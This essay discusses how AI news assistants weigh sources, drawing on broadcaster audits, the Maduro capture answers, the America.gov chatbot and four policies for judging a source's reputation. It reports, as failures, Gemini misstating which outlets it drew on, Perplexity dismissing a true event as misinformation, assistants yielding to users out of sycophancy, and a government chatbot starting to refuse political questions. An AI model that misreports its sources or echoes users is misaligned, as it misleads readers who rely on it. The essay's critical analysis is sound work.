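People already get their news from assistants that nobody has tested in this way. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Among people under 35, it was 16%. Several organisations have audited the answers these users get, but they grade whole answers, so their audits reveal a lot about errors and little about why an assistant relied on a particular source.

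### A chatbot that didn't search

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired attributed the error to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version. On 5 January the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

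Asking one question twice can't show how often this happens, and there was much more coverage to find by 5 January. But it does show that the cutoff alone doesn't explain the wrong answer. It is also a bad sign for judgments about sources, because a question about Maduro's capture is plainly about current events, while a question about a pressure cooker gives the assistant no hint that it should look up who owns the Harwick Courier.

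Perplexity, a search assistant, also denied the capture and said that any sensational claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation". A spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer. Someone who correctly tells an assistant that a newspaper has a new owner could get a similar denial.

The companies advertise up-to-date answers. In statements quoted by CJR, OpenAI says ChatGPT chooses when to search based on the question, Perplexity says its content comes from the web "in real time", and Anthropic says search gives Claude access to content from after its cutoff. These statements are about web pages, not the model's opinion of their publishers.

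### What 22 broadcasters found

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
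| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant errors of fact or quotation were less common, at 20% overall and between 18% and 22% for each of the four assistants. Gemini therefore cited its sources much worse than the others but was not noticeably less accurate.

The graders weren't neutral, since they worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. The assistants have also changed since then. Between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and this one, the share of answers in the BBC's results with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

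Outdated information was one of the most common errors. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. In another answer, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a 2006 BBC article. The article may well have been correct when it appeared, so the BBC's reputation wasn't the problem.

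Other answers relied on sources that deserved little trust. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Some internet providers had blocked the site when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, probably early enough for the assistants' models to have learned about it. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had let him stay in office.

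Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that assistants treat all sources as equally reliable and present blogs alongside established news organisations "without any indication of their differing credibility levels". The complaint could be accurate even though models strongly favoured some names in the experiments, since a model can give one source more weight without any sign of this in its answer.

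An assistant's mistakes can also damage a good source's reputation. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. In one answer to the American broadcaster NPR, it said it was "drawing from NPR sources", but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. In separate BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

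### Why audits can't isolate an outdated reputation

None of the EBU's examples is clearly a case of a model relying on a source that used to be better. An assistant can give a wrong answer because it didn't search, found an old page, misread a current one, or relied on the wrong publisher, and these failures can look the same to someone reading the answer.

The EBU's method makes the last of these especially hard to find. The EBU assessed sourcing by whether the cited page supported the claim, so an assistant that accurately repeated a captured newspaper could pass. It also asked assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, so the audit didn't test which sources they would otherwise have chosen.

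Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a later audit, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half must therefore have failed for some other reason. Because the 90% figure combines all three criteria, it doesn't show how many answers relied on a poor source.

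Auditors could learn more by recording whether the assistant searched and which pages it retrieved. If the assistant relied on a source whose quality had declined when a better one was among the results, they could repeat the question with the two publishers' names swapped. A different answer would show that the names influenced the assistant. Developers are in the best position to run this test because they have the search logs.

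### When an official source has changed

In October 2026, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT questions that a hesitant parent might ask about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, calls the test informal. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and cited the CDC's advice to give two doses. It also said the best available evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism, although the CDC had disputed that statement on its own website since November 2025.

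The testers also pushed for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that such a practice may not be willing to sign exemptions.

ChatGPT's answers separated what the CDC recommends from what the evidence shows about autism. However, the test can't show whether ChatGPT read the CDC's new page and rejected it, or only repeated decades of training text about vaccines. A question about a vaccine too new to appear in that text would be more informative.

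The White House launched America.gov, the US government's chatbot, on 29 September 2026. Its stated rule is to give "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder asked it 37 questions for CBS News and found that it got some right and some wrong (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said on launch day that AI could give patients a "second opinion" better informed than any doctor's. But a second opinion is useful because it is independent, and a chatbot restricted to one government's pages can't compare them with anyone else's.

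This rule would have worked well for vaccine questions in 2024, but the same wording now has a different effect.

America.gov's behaviour changed within about a day. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped the government develop the site. At first the site contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it then stopped answering some political questions, though it still contradicted Trump on other subjects. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers and others got refusals.

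Legum calls the change censorship, which is plausible, but the outputs alone don't show who made it or why. Either way, an assistant is also a source whose reliability can change under the same name, so an audit of one applies only to the date of the test.

### Four policies

A developer could tell an assistant to rely on a source's established reputation until strong evidence appears against it. Most old reputations are still roughly right, and the policy protects honest papers from smear campaigns, because complaints alone wouldn't lower their rating.

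The main objection to this policy is the delay. Suppose a paper with a trust of 0.86 has fallen to 70% accuracy. After about six checked claims, on average, it is more likely to be degraded than sound, but an assistant that insists on 95% certainty needs about 15. Hardly anyone checks 15 claims in a local paper, so the assistant might go on trusting it for years. The policy also doesn't help a new or renamed paper, which has no established reputation to keep.

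Another option is to follow ratings maintained by outsiders, such as NewsGuard or Wikipedia. A newspaper can at least read their criteria and object to the result. If a company whose assistant millions of people consult scored publishers in private, it would have great power over them. But outside raters can take years to notice a gradual decline and have never looked at many local papers, and an assistant that simply adopts their scores will repeat their mistakes.

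The assistant could instead ignore the name and judge each claim by its evidence and corroboration. This works even for a revived domain or a rewritten archive, where the old reputation is worthless, and it treats a renamed newsroom fairly. But some of the most valuable reporting has no corroboration when it appears. A reporter who spends six months investigating a corrupt mayor may be the only source on the day of publication, while ten websites can copy a false rumour within an hour. An assistant that ignores names has little reason to trust the reporter over the websites.

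The remaining policy is to look up the source whenever the stakes are high. This puts the effort where an error would do the most harm, and it can turn up a sale or mass layoffs that the model never learned about. But the assistant has to recognise that the stakes are high and then search, and ChatGPT's first answer about Maduro shows that an assistant may not do this. A search can also return false accusations, such as the story of the 47 closed newspapers.

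An assistant should probably start by checking the evidence for the claim, because solid evidence can make the source's reputation irrelevant. If the evidence doesn't settle it, the assistant needs the reputation as a starting estimate, preferably from a rating that shows its date. Before relying on that estimate for advice that could hurt someone, it should look for recent changes at the source.

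The policies differ most when people disagree about whether a source has changed at all.

| Policy | After a takeover that political camps dispute | When a user says, without proof, that an outlet has been captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the reputation | Trusts the outlet as before, which suits the new owner's defenders | Changes nothing without further evidence |
| Follow outside ratings | Adopts the raters' verdict, which one camp may reject | Changes nothing unless a rater has already acted |
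| Judge the claim | Avoids the dispute if the claim can be checked | Makes the accusation mostly irrelevant |
| Look up the source | Finds agreed facts among many partisan articles | Treats the accusation as a reason to check |

### A disputed takeover

CBS News is a convenient example because it published Gounder's test of America.gov. Critics accuse the network's new management of favouring the Trump administration, while defenders say it is correcting an older liberal slant. Suppose a user asks whether America.gov gives good health advice, and the assistant finds Gounder's article.

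Whether the dispute matters depends on which way the claim points. Say there is a 30% chance that an outlet is captured. A captured outlet gets 60% of its claims right when they favour whoever controls it, and 95% otherwise. An uncaptured one gets 95% right in both cases. Confidence in a claim that favours the alleged controller should then be

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85

while confidence in one that doesn't should stay at 0.95. On the critics' theory, an article that finds fault with the administration's chatbot therefore deserves as much trust as before.

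People who think CBS was slanted against Trump would reach the opposite conclusion, because they would expect an unreformed newsroom to publish criticism of the administration. An assistant that discounts only the claims one camp finds suspicious has taken that camp's side, even if it never says so.

An assistant can avoid choosing a side by checking the article's claim. Anyone can ask America.gov the same questions and compare its answers with medical research. But the chatbot's political answers changed soon after launch, and its health answers may have changed too. A correct answer in December wouldn't prove that Gounder was wrong in September. Screenshots from the time, or someone else's test from the same week, would be better evidence.

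When the claim can't be checked, the assistant should separate the agreed facts from the accusations. It can state that CBS News has a new editor in chief and has dismissed several senior journalists. It should attribute the charge of political interference to the people who make it, and include management's reply. "Captured" is a conclusion about motives, so the assistant shouldn't present it as a fact about ownership.

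An assistant can present both sides fairly without treating their evidence as equal. Axios (2025) reported that after the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, a health department spokesman said the new text reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". An assistant can report that defence in a sentence and still tell a parent that large studies have found no link between the two.

Developers can test an assistant's fairness with mirrored cases. They could invent a newspaper that loses a third of its reporters after a sale, and vary only whether the buyer gives money to Democrats or to Republicans. If the assistant's confidence in the paper falls by 4 points in one version and 12 in the other, the buyer's politics account for the eight-point difference. They should also compare the assistant's confidence before the sale, because Loru and colleagues found that models tend to rate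 right-leaning sites more harshly. A fair assistant might still lower its confidence by different amounts after two real takeovers if there is more evidence of errors for one of them.

### A user's unproven accusation

Suppose a user writes that the Harwick Courier is now a mouthpiece for its owner and that the assistant should ignore it. The user might live in Harwick and know about a change after the model's training cutoff, or might dislike an accurate article.

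The weight of the accusation should depend on how much more often people accuse declined papers than sound ones. If 5% of a declined paper's readers would say this and 2% of a sound paper's readers would, the accusation favours "declined" by 2.5 to 1. The assistant's trust in the paper then falls from 0.86 to 0.71, and its confidence in the paper's next claim falls from 0.91 to 0.88. For a famous national outlet that one political camp always accuses of bias, the two percentages may be almost equal, so another accusation should barely change the assistant's trust.

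So the assistant shouldn't drop the Courier just because a user tells it to. A toolkit that the EBU published alongside its audit lists sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, among the ways assistants fail. If an assistant always accepted such accusations, users could get the answer they wanted by discrediting every source that contradicted it.

A lookup is still worthwhile, since it takes seconds and the user may be right. If it confirms the sale, the assistant should say so and reconsider how much it relies on the paper. If it finds nothing, the assistant should say that it found no report of a change. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because small papers get so little coverage. Telling the user that the accusation is probably misinformation would repeat Perplexity's mistake.

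The accusation also shouldn't affect anyone else's answers. If the assistant stores what it learns about sources, it should save the ownership record it found and leave out the user's opinion. Otherwise a few hundred people could lower a newspaper's standing for everyone by sending the same complaint.

### What to disclose

Most users won't discover a source's problems, so a warning has to be in the answer itself. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People also trust an AI answer only as much as the news brands it cites, according to a survey reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026). An outdated reputation can therefore lead the model to accept a claim and then lead the reader to accept the answer.

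But if an assistant put a warning on every citation, people would soon ignore them all. It should mention that a source has changed when the answer depends on that source and the change could affect what the user does. For example, it needn't mention the Courier's sale to someone who wants a football score.

A useful warning also identifies which part of the source has changed. The health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, for example, suggests that the public avoid the CDC's website in general, and warns those who do use it against its pages on vaccines, reproductive health, environmental science and health equity. It still recommends the flu and wastewater data, because the states and the CDC's scientists largely control the systems that produce them. Readers can apply that reason to other pages and will know to reconsider if control of the data changes.

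The newsletter's author admits to trusting some of the CDC's information only because of weekly conversations with friends and colleagues there. An assistant has no such contacts, so it should give the date of its latest evidence about a source and say what it couldn't establish.

It should also keep its doubts about the source apart from its doubts about the claim. "The Courier was sold" doesn't mean "this article is wrong", and a user who hears only about the sale might reject an accurate article. In the pressure cooker case, the answer could read:

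> I recommend that you stop using the cooker for now. The safety regulator's recall notice covers every cooker of this model, whenever it was sold. The Harwick Courier reported this week that the recall covers only cookers sold before March, but I found no other source for that limit. The manufacturer can confirm which model you have. A holding company bought the Courier last year and dismissed most of its reporters. I found no independent check of the paper's accuracy since then, so I don't know whether its reporting has got worse. My advice doesn't depend on that, because the regulator's notice is the official record of what the recall covers.
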